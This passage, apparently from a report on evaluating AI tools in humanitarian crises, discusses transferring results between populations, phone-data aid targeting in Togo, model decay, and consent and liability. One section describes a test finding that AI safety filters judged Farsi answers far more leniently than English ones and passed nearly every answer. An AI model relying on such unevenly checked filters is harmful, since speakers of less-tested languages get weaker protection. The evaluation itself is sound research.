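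Penda could supply that many. It handles about 400,000 visits a year, and if patients qualified and consented at the same rates as in the first study, it would reach 139,000 in about nine months. Phoning all those patients would be harder. The researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial, and Mateen is now working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Each new clinic network could supply some of the missing evidence if it gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians first and followed up both groups' patients.

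## Whether findings from one crisis hold elsewhere

Some health systems that adopt AI Consult may run clinics in camps, where the second Nairobi trial would be weak evidence because of the patients it excluded. Similarly, a chatbot that did well in one camp may do badly in the next war, or in a peaceful city where people ask different questions.

### Reweighting results for a new population

If a tool affects some groups differently from others, researchers can estimate its effect in a new place from the results they already have for each group:

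effect in the new place = w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + …

Here e₁ is the effect measured in the first group, w₁ is that group's share of the people in the new place, and so on for the other groups.

Suppose researchers test a diagnostic tool in a city where 80% of patients are adults and 20% are young children. The tool prevents 10 treatment failures per 1,000 adults but causes 5 per 1,000 young children, because its developers trained it mostly on adults' records. In the city, it prevents a net 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 failures per 1,000 patients. An agency then considers using it in a camp where 30% of patients are adults and 70% are young children. The same calculation for the camp gives 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the tool would cause a net 0.5 failures per 1,000 patients there. The camp estimate is also less certain, because it depends mainly on the tool's effect on young children, and the city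 trial included few of them.

The formula doesn't work for a group that nobody has observed. Suppose a fifth of the camp's patients are severely malnourished, and the city trial had no such patients. If the rest are split between adults and children as before, the tool prevents −0.4 + 0.2x failures per 1,000 patients overall, where x is the unknown number it prevents per 1,000 malnourished patients. If it prevents 10 failures per 1,000 malnourished patients, it prevents 1.6 per 1,000 overall, and if it causes 10, it causes 2.4 overall. A larger trial in the city would not narrow that range.

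The formula also fails when the tool's effect itself changes. Perhaps adults in the city benefited because the tool prompted nurses to order blood tests. If the camp's laboratory has run out of supplies, the benefit to adults might fall from 10 to 2. In the camp without malnourished patients, the true effect would then be 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 5 = −2.9, while the formula would still give −0.5. Researchers could not detect this problem from the city's data, but any nurse in the camp could point it out.

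### Choosing who gets cash in Togo

Togo's government launched an emergency cash programme, Novissi, in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households. The first payments went to informal workers around the capital, but the government used AI for a rural expansion that November. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped design and evaluate the expansion.

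A model first estimated local wealth from satellite images, and the government used the estimates to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. Surveyors then phoned 8,915 mobile subscribers thought to live there and asked about their possessions and circumstances. The researchers trained a second model to predict poverty from how these people used their phones, then scored the other subscribers with it. People had to register by phone, and the programme had enough money to pay the 29% with the lowest scores. GiveDirectly, the charity that partnered with the government, says that over 140,000 people received payments.

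The researchers used the survey to simulate other ways of choosing 29% of people and counted how many of the poorest 29% each method would have missed. They did the same for a hypothetical nationwide programme, using an in-person survey from 2018 and 2019.

| Way of choosing recipients | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, nationwide programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
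| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty score | not tested | 40% |
| Formula based on a household survey | not tested | 37% |

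The last three methods need recent information about every household, which Togo did not have. Of the methods available for the rural programme, phone records did best, but they still missed more than half of the poorest people. In the nationwide simulation, paying farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model, and the household survey formula did much better. The results support using phone records in a rural emergency, but not in an ordinary national programme where there is time to visit people. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* likewise notes that traditional methods may do better when more time and data are available.

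The rural figures identify the poorest people with a formula that captures only about 48% of the variation in consumption, because the phone survey did not measure consumption itself. The researchers trained the phone model to predict the output of that same formula, which may make the model look more accurate than it is.

The comparison also covered only people with phones. In the earlier in-person survey, 71% of rural men owned a phone, compared with 33% of rural women. Aiken and colleagues found that their model was no more likely to exclude women wrongly than men, but they could check this only for households with a phone number, and the model had no data on women without phones. If half of the poor adults in a district have phones, a model that identifies 47% of poor phone users will reach fewer than a quarter of all poor adults. Phone ownership had probably risen by 2020, and people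 could register a SIM card on a borrowed phone, so lack of a phone may have excluded fewer people in Togo than these figures suggest.

### How fast the predictions age

The rural programme worked as well as it did partly because the survey was only weeks old. When Aiken and colleagues repeated the simulation with a model and phone records from about 18 months earlier, the share of the poorest people that the model identified fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, which is most of the 8-point advantage over paying everyone in the poorest prefectures. The age of the data may not explain the whole loss, because the older survey also covered the entire country and took place in person.

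Retraining doesn't always help. *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) followed 505 phone users in Haiti from 2018 to 2021. The original model's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's wealth in 2018 and 0.37 at the follow-up, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A model trained on the new survey and new phone records did worse, at 0.32. The researchers point to the pandemic and to the spread of apps such as WhatsApp, whose calls do not appear in phone companies' records. If so, the records had become less informative. The people who could still be reached were also wealthier and better educated than those who dropped out.

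Models that use household surveys also become less accurate over time. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used data from four African countries and found that such models start with average error rates of about 42%, which rise by 1.7 percentage points a year. Roughly three-quarters of the increase came from changes in the households and a quarter from the model. An agency that retrains its model but keeps its old list of households would therefore fix only the smaller problem. The researchers recommend updating both every one to three years in ordinary programmes, but a flood can make a list out of date overnight.

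A model built in ordinary times works particularly badly after a sudden shock. The World Bank explains that the usual predictors of poverty, such as housing, education and possessions, barely change when a family's welfare collapses. A man who lost his job last week still has the same house and education, so the model gives him the same score. A more sophisticated algorithm doesn't help, because the data don't show that his situation has changed.

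Phone records respond faster in principle, but they reveal long-term poverty much better than present hunger. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared models in four countries. The correlation with household wealth ranged from 0.20 in Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo, while the correlation with food security never exceeded 0.17. Part of the gap between countries came from the samples. The Togolese survey covered rich and poor people across the country, while the Afghan one covered rural households in a single province, where wealth varied less. Within Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, accuracy was lower among rural people alone. It is likely to fall similarly in a camp where almost everyone is poor.

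In *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data*, Blumenstock (2018) found that the same general method worked in both Rwanda and Afghanistan, but a model trained in one country could not be used in the other.

### COVID-19 prediction models

During the covid-19 pandemic, researchers built hundreds of models to predict who would catch the virus, who would need intensive care and who would die. Laure Wynants and colleagues tracked these models in a review that they kept updating, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020). They had found 232 models by July 2020 and 731 by the final version in 2022.

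The final version concentrated on 606 models that predicted infection or its outcome. The reviewers judged 545 to be at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. A high risk of bias means that the reported accuracy can't be trusted, though the model may still predict well. The most common fault, found in 408 models, was too few patients. With 20 measurements on each of 50 patients, a computer will almost always find some pattern that separates those who died from those who lived, and that pattern may not hold at another hospital.

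Researchers later tested some of the more credible models on the records of 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries. Accuracy varied greatly from place to place, and even the best models needed adjusting before local use. Another review, *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation*, found five scores at low risk of bias and recommended only one, the 4C Mortality Score, which a British team had built from the records of tens of thousands of patients.

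Treatment also changed while researchers were building the models. A model that had correctly learned the death rate among patients on ventilators before doctors began using dexamethasone would soon have overestimated their risk of death, through no fault in its design.

### What volunteers in Sudan reported

In a war, local facts can change within days. Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, studied Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network of more than 700 local groups whose volunteers provide food, medical help and other aid. They surveyed 89 volunteers, of whom 49 used generative AI in this work, and interviewed 15 people in August and September 2026.

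Volunteers often turned to AI when fighting cut them off from experts, which is also when they were least able to check its answers. One used Google's Gemini to judge from photographs whether shadows would fall on the solar panels of a dialysis centre. He had no measuring tape and did not expect to be able to return, but he could discuss the answer with the engineer, who had already allowed for the shadows. Another volunteer imagined a girl having a seizure in a shelter where nobody could check the AI's advice, at a time when taking her to a doctor would put her life at risk.

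A third volunteer said a project might cost $600 to $1,000 when he designed it, but that prices and the exchange rate would have changed by the time he carried it out a week later. Web search can't fully solve this, because the new prices may not be written down anywhere yet. A test of how well a chatbot estimates costs in Sudan could be out of date before anyone publishes it, while a test of how well it tidies up a report might stay valid for longer.

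Ali and colleagues warn that their sample probably under-represents volunteers in the most difficult conditions. Volunteers generally needed a device, a connection and some safety to take part, although a few carried the survey to offline colleagues. One man who had worked on the front line used to hide his phone or leave it at the hospital, because "having a phone was itself a crime". The people the volunteers help may differ even more from the sample. One interviewee said that many people near the border with Chad do not understand Arabic. An agency that judged a chatbot from its logs would learn nothing about such people.

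The study also can't show whether the AI's answers were right. All but one of the volunteers invited to share their screens declined, for security and privacy reasons. Three said they kept sensitive details out of AI tools but then described work that seemed to involve uploading names, numbers or original records. The interviews are good evidence of why people use AI in a war and what they fear from it, but weak evidence of how much it helps or harms them.

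### Safety filters in English and Farsi

The people in a test may also speak a different language from the people who will use the tool. Many chatbots have a filter, or guardrail, often a second AI model that checks answers against written rules. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, the company Mozilla.ai tested three such filters. Its team asked three chatbots the same 30 questions about asylum, first in English and then in Farsi. A researcher fluent in both languages scored the answers, and each filter judged them against the same rules in English and in Farsi.

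The researcher rated all three chatbots lower in Farsi than in English. Her average score for Mistral Small fell from 4.10 out of 5 in English to 3.55 in Farsi. A filter called FlowJudge gave those Farsi answers about 4.7, more than a point above her score, while its English scores were only 0.4 points above hers. A developer who tested the filter only in English would therefore have overestimated how well it protected Farsi speakers.

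When the team translated the rules into Farsi and left the answers unchanged, a second filter, Glider, changed its score by at least two points for 36% to 53% of answers, depending on the chatbot. A third filter, which used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, reversed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. These rates show how the language of the rules affected the filters, not how much worse the chatbots served Farsi speakers. FlowJudge's scores hardly changed, but it passed nearly every answer, so its consistency doesn't show that it was reliable.

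In one question, an Iranian in Milan asked how many days he had to appeal a rejected asylum claim. The chatbots answered around 15 or 30 days, and their answers sometimes differed between English and Farsi. FlowJudge rated an answer "fully compliant" and factual, although it could not look up the law.

This was a small test with one human judge, and two of the filters were run only once. The chatbots, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also several generations old. Newer ones may have closed the gap, but finding out would require repeating the test.

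### When the supplier changes the model

When a supplier replaces a model, experience with the old version is a reasonable starting point, but it can't show which behaviours have changed. In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, 11 behaviours were markedly more or less common than in the previous model.

An agency can check whether its findings still hold for a new version of a chatbot with less work than starting again. Suppose staff have followed up 3,000 people who each asked the old version one question, and found no serious harm. They put the same questions to the new version, and it gives the same advice in 2,940 cases. Experts then need to read only the 60 answers that differ. The earlier follow-up remains useful for the other 2,940, as long as local clinics are still open and the law hasn't changed. The method is less useful for long conversations, because one different reply can lead the user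 to ask something else.

Test results can also become out of date when the model stays the same. In *Operationalizing AI for Good*, Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that finds news of violence affecting aid work for Insecurity Insight, an organisation that supplies data to aid agencies. They ran it beside the old system for two weeks before launch and chose a setting at which about 90% of the English articles it selected should be relevant. In the first four months after launch, the figure was 92%, close to the trial estimate. But accuracy fell in the last month in all three languages, probably because the news had changed.

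The same project shows that a live measurement can itself be wrong. On articles about food security, the classifier scored 0.68 out of 1 in the laboratory but 0.01 in use. The developers found that reviewers had been following unclear instructions and had left many relevant articles unlabelled, so the low score was not reliable evidence that the model had failed.

### Are crises good stress tests?

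Supporters of learning from crises can argue that a tool that works in a war will work anywhere, while critics can answer that each crisis is too particular for people to learn much from it about the next.

The first claim is plausible only when the tool has to do the same task in the later setting under easier conditions. If damage-mapping software works through smoke and cloud, it will probably work on a clear day. But a camp often differs from a city without being harder in every respect. Camp residents may ask a chatbot mostly about food and shelter, with staff checking its answers, while people in the city ask about debt or depression and nobody checks. Even a perfect record in the camp would then be no evidence of how well the chatbot answers questions about debt or depression.

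The second claim has more support for numerical results. Novissi's advantage shrank in a nationwide simulation, the Rwandan model could not be used in Afghanistan, and most of the COVID-19 models were unreliable even before anyone used them at another hospital. Medicine has the same difficulty. Death rates among patients given ZMapp were very different in the two Ebola epidemics.

Yet systems fail for similar reasons in different crises. A system that depends on phones misses people in need both in Togo, where poor people lack phones, and in Sudan, where volunteers hide them. Old data weakened predictions in Togo and Haiti, and a test in English can miss a chatbot's faults in Farsi wherever it is used. An agency can keep a list of these faults and check for each one before launching a system in a new crisis. It can infer much less about that crisis from a system's clean record in an earlier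 one.

Error rates have to be measured again in each new place. This doesn't always require a full trial, since a few hundred follow-up calls may show whether an earlier result still roughly holds. But staff have to make those calls in every new crisis, and each time they ask people who depend on the agency to help it find out whether its tool is safe.

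## Whether people in an emergency can consent

An agency that phones camp residents to learn whether its tool has harmed them will usually ask their permission first, and most residents will probably give it. The value of that permission depends on what staff told them, what they understood, what they expected to happen if they refused, and whether they can change their minds later.

### The parts of consent

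Lee (2010), in *Informed consent*, compared six influential sets of rules for medical research, beginning with the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi experiments. All six make consent central and require researchers to explain a study in language participants understand, without pressuring them to join. The 2002 CIOMS guidelines listed 26 things to tell each participant, including what other treatments were available. In short, researchers must ensure disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the power to withdraw.

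An agency testing a chatbot can't tell refugees how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice, because the test is meant to find that out. It can still tell them that a computer program writes the answers, that nobody has measured the program's mistakes in their camp, and where to find a human adviser. Even an honest notice goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model. If a model ranks households for aid, the families never use it themselves and may not know it exists, so staff have to seek them out to tell them about it.

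People can also hear an explanation without understanding it. In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues described the "therapeutic misconception", in which patients in a trial assume that doctors choose every treatment for the patient's own good. A refugee who gets an AI-generated answer under an aid agency's logo may also assume that a caseworker has checked it. Staff can test for this by asking her to explain the arrangement in her own words.

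Consent is voluntary only if people can refuse without penalty and know that they can. *The quality of informed consent* (Mandava, Pace and colleagues, 2012) reviewed studies from rich and poor countries and found that trial participants in poorer countries were less likely to say they could refuse or leave, and more likely to worry about the consequences of doing so.

People should be able to withdraw and get help when they do. Sen and colleagues list follow-up care for people who leave among the standards for medical challenge studies. A chatbot user can stop typing, but if the supplier has already trained a model on her messages, deleting them won't remove what the model learned. A household can't leave a ranking unless the agency has another way to assess that household.

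### Need, dependence and exploitation

McDonald, Sandvik and Jacobsen point out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that refusing to take part may mean refusing life-saving help. This point can support three different claims: that desperate need makes consent invalid, that dependence on the agency asking for consent makes it invalid, and that the agency exploits people even if their consent is valid.

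The claim that need invalidates consent is the weakest. A woman with a burst appendix agrees to surgery because she will die without it, and nobody thinks the surgeon has assaulted her. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti would call her choice non-voluntary, since she makes it only because the alternative is unacceptable. If that is right, consent can be valid without being voluntary in Olsaretti's sense. Otherwise, patients who would die without surgery could never validly consent to it.

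Philosophers have mostly looked instead at what the person asking for consent does. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Robert Nozick distinguished threats, which leave people worse off if they refuse, from offers, which don't. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book also called *Coercion*, argued that "worse off" should be measured against what people have a right to. An agency that keeps its help desk open and also invites refugees to try a chatbot is making an offer. If it closes the desk and advises only those who join the test, it is making a threat, provided the refugees were entitled to the advice. People who disagree about whether such consent is valid may therefore be disagreeing about what refugees are owed.

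Dependence gives more reason for doubt, because people may consent out of fear even when nobody has threatened them. A mother who collects food from an agency every month may agree to join its study because she fears that refusing would count against her. Her consent is then defective even if the agency would never have punished her, and the agency could have foreseen her fear. The agency can reduce the problem by having someone from outside ask for consent and by keeping people's answers from the staff who distribute food. Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, add that being subject to somebody else's will can itself harm a person's interests, even when her consent is valid.

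A related worry is undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it impairs people's judgment about risk. Ezekiel Emanuel has argued that this cannot happen in a properly reviewed study, because the ethics committee will have ruled out unreasonable risks. Halpern and colleagues (2021) offered Americans different sums, up to $500, to join two real trials, and found no evidence that larger payments made people overlook the risks. Neither point is very reassuring in a camp, where few deployments go through review and food is worth more to a hungry family than $500 is to most Americans.

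Exploitation is a separate wrong from invalid consent. Wertheimer argued that a deal can be exploitative even when both people understand it, agree to it and gain from it, if the gains are divided unfairly. A refugee might sensibly give a company her conversations in exchange for a useful chatbot, and the company might still be taking unfair advantage of her weak bargaining position. The company might fix this by offering her better terms, but not by improving the consent form.

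### Consent and the law of duress

McDonald and his co-authors also claim that consent given under threat to life is legally invalid. The doctrine of duress might support them, but the law on contracts of adhesion does not. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, if the other side's improper threat left someone no reasonable alternative to agreeing, she can either cancel the agreement or keep it. Only physical compulsion, such as forcing her hand to sign, prevents a contract from forming.

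Danger from a flood doesn't usually amount to duress on its own, because the agency didn't make the threat. In maritime law, which has long dealt with bargains made in mortal danger, the fairness of the terms also matters. The 1989 International Convention on Salvage lets a court annul or modify a rescue contract made under the influence of danger if its terms are inequitable. In a 1903 English case, a tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope" from a ship in trouble, and the court awarded him £200 instead. French law comes closer to the critics' concern because, since 2016, it has treated abuse of another person's dependence as duress if it brings a manifestly excessive advantage.

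The claim is therefore wrong as stated, though courts can step in when someone profits unfairly from an emergency. Contract law is also an imperfect guide, because contracts bind people to their promises, whereas research participants may withdraw at any time.

### The meningitis trial in Kano

In early 1996 Nigeria had its worst recorded epidemic of bacterial meningitis, which killed almost 12,000 people in six months. In the northern city of Kano, Médecins Sans Frontières was treating patients for free with chloramphenicol, a cheap antibiotic that WHO endorsed for such epidemics. The American company Pfizer wanted to test a new antibiotic, trovafloxacin (Trovan), which analysts expected to earn a billion dollars. If it worked as a pill, it would spare children painful injections, and clinics would need fewer skilled staff.

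Lee describes how Pfizer drew up a plan within six weeks of hearing about the epidemic. Its team arrived on April 3 and chose 200 sick children at the city's Infectious Disease Hospital, giving some the new drug Trovan and the others ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic. Five children given Trovan and six given ceftriaxone died. Other children were left blind, deaf or paralysed, though meningitis can also cause these disabilities. If there were about 100 children in each group, the true difference in death rates could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 percentage points in Trovan's favour to 5 points against it. This range is too wide to show that Trovan was as good as ceftriaxone.

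The families later alleged that Pfizer had deliberately given the comparison group too little ceftriaxone. After a full first injection, staff had cut the daily dose to a third because the injections were painful. Hoffmann-La Roche, which made ceftriaxone, said this could have made the drug less effective and skewed the comparison. Pfizer replied in its *Statement of Defence of 1st and 2nd Defendants*, filed in a Nigerian court, that even the lower dose was about 620 times what was needed to kill the bacteria. It also cited a 2003 study sponsored by Médecins Sans Frontières in which a single full injection was effective. This is a good answer about the dose, although the 2003 results were not available in 1996.

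Pfizer's follow-up is harder to defend. The protocol called for a second blood test after five days, to identify children who weren't responding, but the team mostly skipped it for lack of staff. The team left after about two weeks, and the protocol didn't provide for long-term monitoring.

Eleven deaths among 200 children is 5.5%, about half the epidemic's overall death rate of 10.7%. The children in the trial may have been less ill than other patients, so these figures don't show whether the trial prevented deaths or caused them. The complaint about consent doesn't depend on the answer. Pfizer's own protocol required staff to offer parents a consent document, or read it to them, in English or Hausa. According to Lee, the company could produce no evidence that staff had told parents that the treatment was experimental, that they could refuse it, or that they could get standard treatment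 free at the same site. Many parents later said they hadn't known about any experiment. Pfizer called the missing paperwork a procedural error and maintained that parents had consented orally.

Parents in Kano had a real alternative close by and would have lost little by refusing Pfizer, but they needed somebody to tell them they had that choice. Desperation was therefore not the main obstacle to consent.

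Pfizer's defence also lists several official approvals, but they are less reassuring than the list suggests. Pfizer sent Nigeria's drug regulator a sample of the letter the company needed, and the regulator approved the export of the drugs for "investigational use" on the day it received the full protocol. The federal health ministry's letter described the shipment as donated emergency supplies. Kano's health ministry allowed Pfizer's staff to help treat patients. In 2001 the Washington Post reported that the hospital ethics committee's approval letter had been backdated, and that the committee did not exist at the time of the trial.

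Families sued Pfizer in Kano in 2001 but dropped the case after long delays. They also sued in New York under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners bring claims in American courts for certain violations of international law. A judge dismissed the claims, but in January 2009 an appeals court revived them by two votes to one. According to CRIN, a children's rights organisation, the majority held that international law forbids medical experiments on people who have not consented. The dissenting judge thought the ban applied only to states. Pfizer argued in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009) that the families had not alleged that Nigerian officials knew of the missing consent, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

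Pfizer settled with Kano State in 2009 for $75 million. It settled with the families in the American case in February 2011, on confidential terms. In November 2014 it made final payments under the Kano settlement to 14 victims who had passed DNA tests. The appeals court had decided only that the American case could proceed if the allegations were true, so no court ruled on what staff had told the parents.

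### Fingerprints and rations

Refugee agencies seek consent from far more people when they register refugees by fingerprint and iris scan, which Sandvik and colleagues class as humanitarian experimentation. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering the Rohingya, a persecuted minority who had fled Myanmar. Those who registered received a card they needed to get food, health care and other services.

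UNHCR's *News comment* (2021) says that staff asked each family two separate questions: whether aid organisations in Bangladesh could use its data, and whether Bangladesh could share the data with Myanmar to establish the family's right to return. Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that 23 of the 24 refugees interviewed said nobody had asked them the question about Myanmar. One noticed on his way home that the box for agreeing to the sharing was marked "yes" on his receipt. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one man who remembered the question had agreed because he didn't think he could refuse and still get the card. Twenty-one later found their names among those Myanmar had cleared for return, and went into hiding.

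UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said staff had counselled families in their own languages and confirmed each family's consent at least twice, and that those who refused received the same aid as everyone else. It told Human Rights Watch it had found no harm to refugees from the sharing, but conceded that some would have benefited from a fuller explanation. It also said it had done several risk assessments, but not the full data protection assessment its policy called for.

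Human Rights Watch's sample was small and weighted towards people who had reason to be angry. But in *The ejajot of Rohingya refugees in the age of digital humanitarianism*, Hossain, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) report similar complaints from seven focus groups and 12 interviews. Many refugees didn't know the English term "informed consent" but recognised the idea as *ejajot*, a Rohingya word for giving permission to someone you trust. None felt that anyone had obtained their *ejajot*. Many alleged that officials had informally told people who resisted registration that they would lose their rations. Hossain and colleagues also had the impression that the lack of *ejajot* was not a pressing concern for the refugees, and wondered whether Human Rights Watch had set too high a standard.

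Knowing how many refugees refused to have their data shared would help to settle the dispute, but UNHCR told Human Rights Watch only that the vast majority had agreed. Refugees had protested in 2018 partly because they feared that the data would be used to send them back. If almost nobody refused despite this fear, many probably didn't know that they could.

Some Rohingya refugees lost aid in 2025 because they refused to be registered at all, which is different from refusing to share data with Myanmar. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) describes 300 to 400 families, many of them in the camps since the early 1990s, who lost their rations and cooking fuel after declining to give fingerprints and iris scans. One refugee quoted in *No fingerprint, no food* (2025), an opinion piece in the Dhaka Tribune, said: "They said it was optional, then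 they took away our food." UNHCR confirmed in a letter that unregistered people could receive no humanitarian assistance. It defended biometrics as a way to prevent fraud and keep donors' confidence, and said the families could still get health care, which refugees disputed.

On Wertheimer's test, requiring fingerprints for food was a threat if the families were entitled to food because they needed it, and The Diplomat cites UNHCR guidance that aid should be based on need. The agency could reasonably check that nobody collected two rations, but it had fed many of these families for decades, so it should have been able to find a check that didn't require their fingerprints.

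Refugees have also lost control over later uses of their data. By January 2026 Myanmar had checked about 355,000 of the people on the lists Bangladesh sent it, according to BNI's *Bangladesh shares data of over 829,000 Rohingya with Myanmar for repatriation*. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* says that more Bangladeshi bodies, including the passport department and the Election Commission, will gain access to the joint records. Refugees do not need to take any action, but those who refuse the processing may be deregistered and lose aid. UNHCR says that Bangladesh has promised not to pass these data to Myanmar, but even if it keeps that promise, it cannot recall the files it has already sent.

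### Substitutes for individual consent

Medicine has several procedures for studies where researchers cannot get each person's consent beforehand. These procedures suit a chatbot, which people choose to use, much better than a model that ranks households without their involvement.

| Substitute | Main conditions | Aid chatbot | Model that ranks households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred consent | Treatment can't wait; researchers ask as soon as the patient or family can decide | Rarely needed, since a user can read a notice first | Comes too late for a family that has already missed a payment |
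| US exception for emergency research | Life-threatening condition; unsatisfactory existing treatment; patient unable to consent and no time to find a representative; prospect of direct benefit | Doesn't apply to someone able to type a question | Doesn't apply, because poverty doesn't stop people from making decisions |
| Community permission | Leaders who represent the people affected; usually an addition to individual consent | Can expose local risks before launch | Useful, but leaders may favour their own supporters |
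| Consent by site | A manager allows the site to take part; individuals still consent unless a committee waives this | Works if residents can ignore the chatbot and refuse follow-up | Hard to justify, because missing a payment may be more than a minimal risk |
| Opting out | People know about the study, understand it and have a real chance to object | Works for keeping or reusing conversations | Requires another fair way to get aid |

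A large African trial shows the value of deferred consent. From 2009 to 2011, doctors in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda tested rapid infusions of fluid, which guidelines recommended, in children with severe infections and poor circulation. When there was no time for the full consent procedure, they asked parents for spoken agreement and sought written consent later. Within 48 hours, about 10.5% of the children given rapid infusions had died, compared with 7.3% of the others. If the trial had required written consent first, doctors might have kept using a harmful treatment for years.

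The American exception, which dates from 1996, also requires researchers to consult the community beforehand, announce the study publicly before and after it, and appoint an independent board to monitor the data. The exception would suit a model that helps to treat unconscious earthquake victims, but not one that advises refugees who are awake and able to answer.

Community leaders can tell an agency things that individuals are afraid to say, but they don't always speak for residents. One refugee told Human Rights Watch that the government had appointed the camp representative who informed him he was on a return list. A camp manager who works for the agency testing a model has a similar conflict of interest. The Ottawa Statement, a 2012 set of guidelines for cluster trials, therefore allows such gatekeepers to approve a site's participation but not to consent on behalf of the people there.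 Like the Common Rule, it lets an ethics committee waive individual consent only for minimal-risk studies that would otherwise be infeasible.

Opting out is simple for chatbot records, as long as people who object can keep using the service. But CIOMS warns that opt-outs may be unsuitable for research on stored health data when people are especially vulnerable, so an agency would do better to ask refugees for permission before reusing what they wrote.

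With a fixed budget, a household can't fully escape a ranking model by opting out. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 households in the invented camp ask for residents' committees to assess them instead. The agency has 4,000 payments, so it sets aside 400 for this group. If these households are poorer than average, 400 is too few, but the agency can't find that out without comparing them with the households they asked to be assessed separately from. Running the model in shadow mode first avoids this problem, because a family can then keep its records out of the test without reducing its chance of getting cash.

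## Who bears the risks and who receives the benefits

A family can agree freely to a test and still get a bad deal. Suppose it lets an agency rank it with a new model, loses a cash payment through the model's mistake, and leaves the camp before anyone fixes the fault. The company keeps the improved model and sells it elsewhere. Risks and gains often fall unevenly in this way:

| Party | What it may gain | What it may lose | Position when the system errs |
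|---|---|---|---|
| People served | Faster advice, money or treatment | Health, money or legal status | Can complain, but may struggle to prove what went wrong |
| People wrongly left out | Nothing | A payment, a visit or a vaccination | May not know that the agency used a model |
| Local staff | Less paperwork | Jobs, and the trust of people the model turns away | Hear the complaints, often without power to change the result |
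| Aid agency | Lower costs and more interest from donors | Its reputation | Has legal immunity if it belongs to the UN |
| Donor | More people reached for each dollar | Money spent on a tool that fails | Rarely faces a claim |
| Developer | Data, evidence and publicity | A customer | Often limits its liability by contract |
| Later users elsewhere | A tool whose faults others have found | Little, unless early results mislead them | May have regulators and courts to turn to |

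Averages can hide these losses. In the invented camp, the model missed 100 more of the neediest households than the residents' committees did. In effect, it moved 100 payments from needier families to less needy ones. The agency spent the same amount either way, so its accounts would show no loss.

### Who can claim compensation

UN agencies are the hardest to sue. A 1946 convention protects the UN from national courts unless the UN waives its immunity, but also requires it to offer another way to settle private claims. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' compensation claims, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. The UN later apologised and announced a $400 million plan to help Haiti, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

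People can sue an ordinary charity if they can find a lawyer, a court willing to hear the case and a record of what the AI system did. Even then, someone who didn't receive a cash payment may have had no legal right to it.

The refugee has even less recourse against the developer, because they have no contract with it. The agency does, but the terms tend to favour the developer. OpenAI's 2023 business terms, for example, capped the company's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous year. They also made the customer cover other people's claims about applications it had built with the model. Vinck and Pham observe that few organisations read such terms, let alone negotiate them.

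Some agencies never decided to use AI. Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI*, draws on 70 interviews for the digital rights group Access Now and finds that AI often arrives through updates to software an organisation already has. In one of his examples, reported in CDAC Network's *Governance, procurement and the frontline*, a routine update turned a simple helpline chatbot into an AI system, and the organisation had to close the service. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, call this kind of position "responsibility without control".

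Better contracts could help. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the British government, recommends that every humanitarian AI contract define who is liable when errors harm the people affected, and that agencies treat a supplier's refusal as a red line. It also notes that suppliers rarely design ways to remedy harm in humanitarian settings, and that appeals often go no further than the staff who use the software. But if a clause only makes the supplier repay the agency, the refugees who were harmed get nothing unless the agency passes the money on.

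The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software marketed after December 9, 2026, will let people claim compensation for death, injury or damaged property without proving negligence. It doesn't cover a missed cash payment, and someone in a camp outside Europe may find it very hard to use.

Under the CIOMS guidelines for medical research, participants harmed by a study should get free treatment and compensation, whoever was at fault. An agency that calls its pilot a service rather than research avoids this duty. COVAX, which supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, offers a precedent for compensation in emergencies. It set up a fund for people seriously injured by the vaccines, who could claim without proving that anyone was at fault. A small charge on each dose paid for the fund.

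An aid agency could do the same on a small scale. If each payment in the invented camp was worth $50, paying the 300 families the model missed would cost $15,000, and the developer could deposit the money before launch. The families would be hard to find because they don't know about the model's mistake, whereas someone injured by a vaccine usually knows about the injection. The fund would therefore have to pay for home visits as well.

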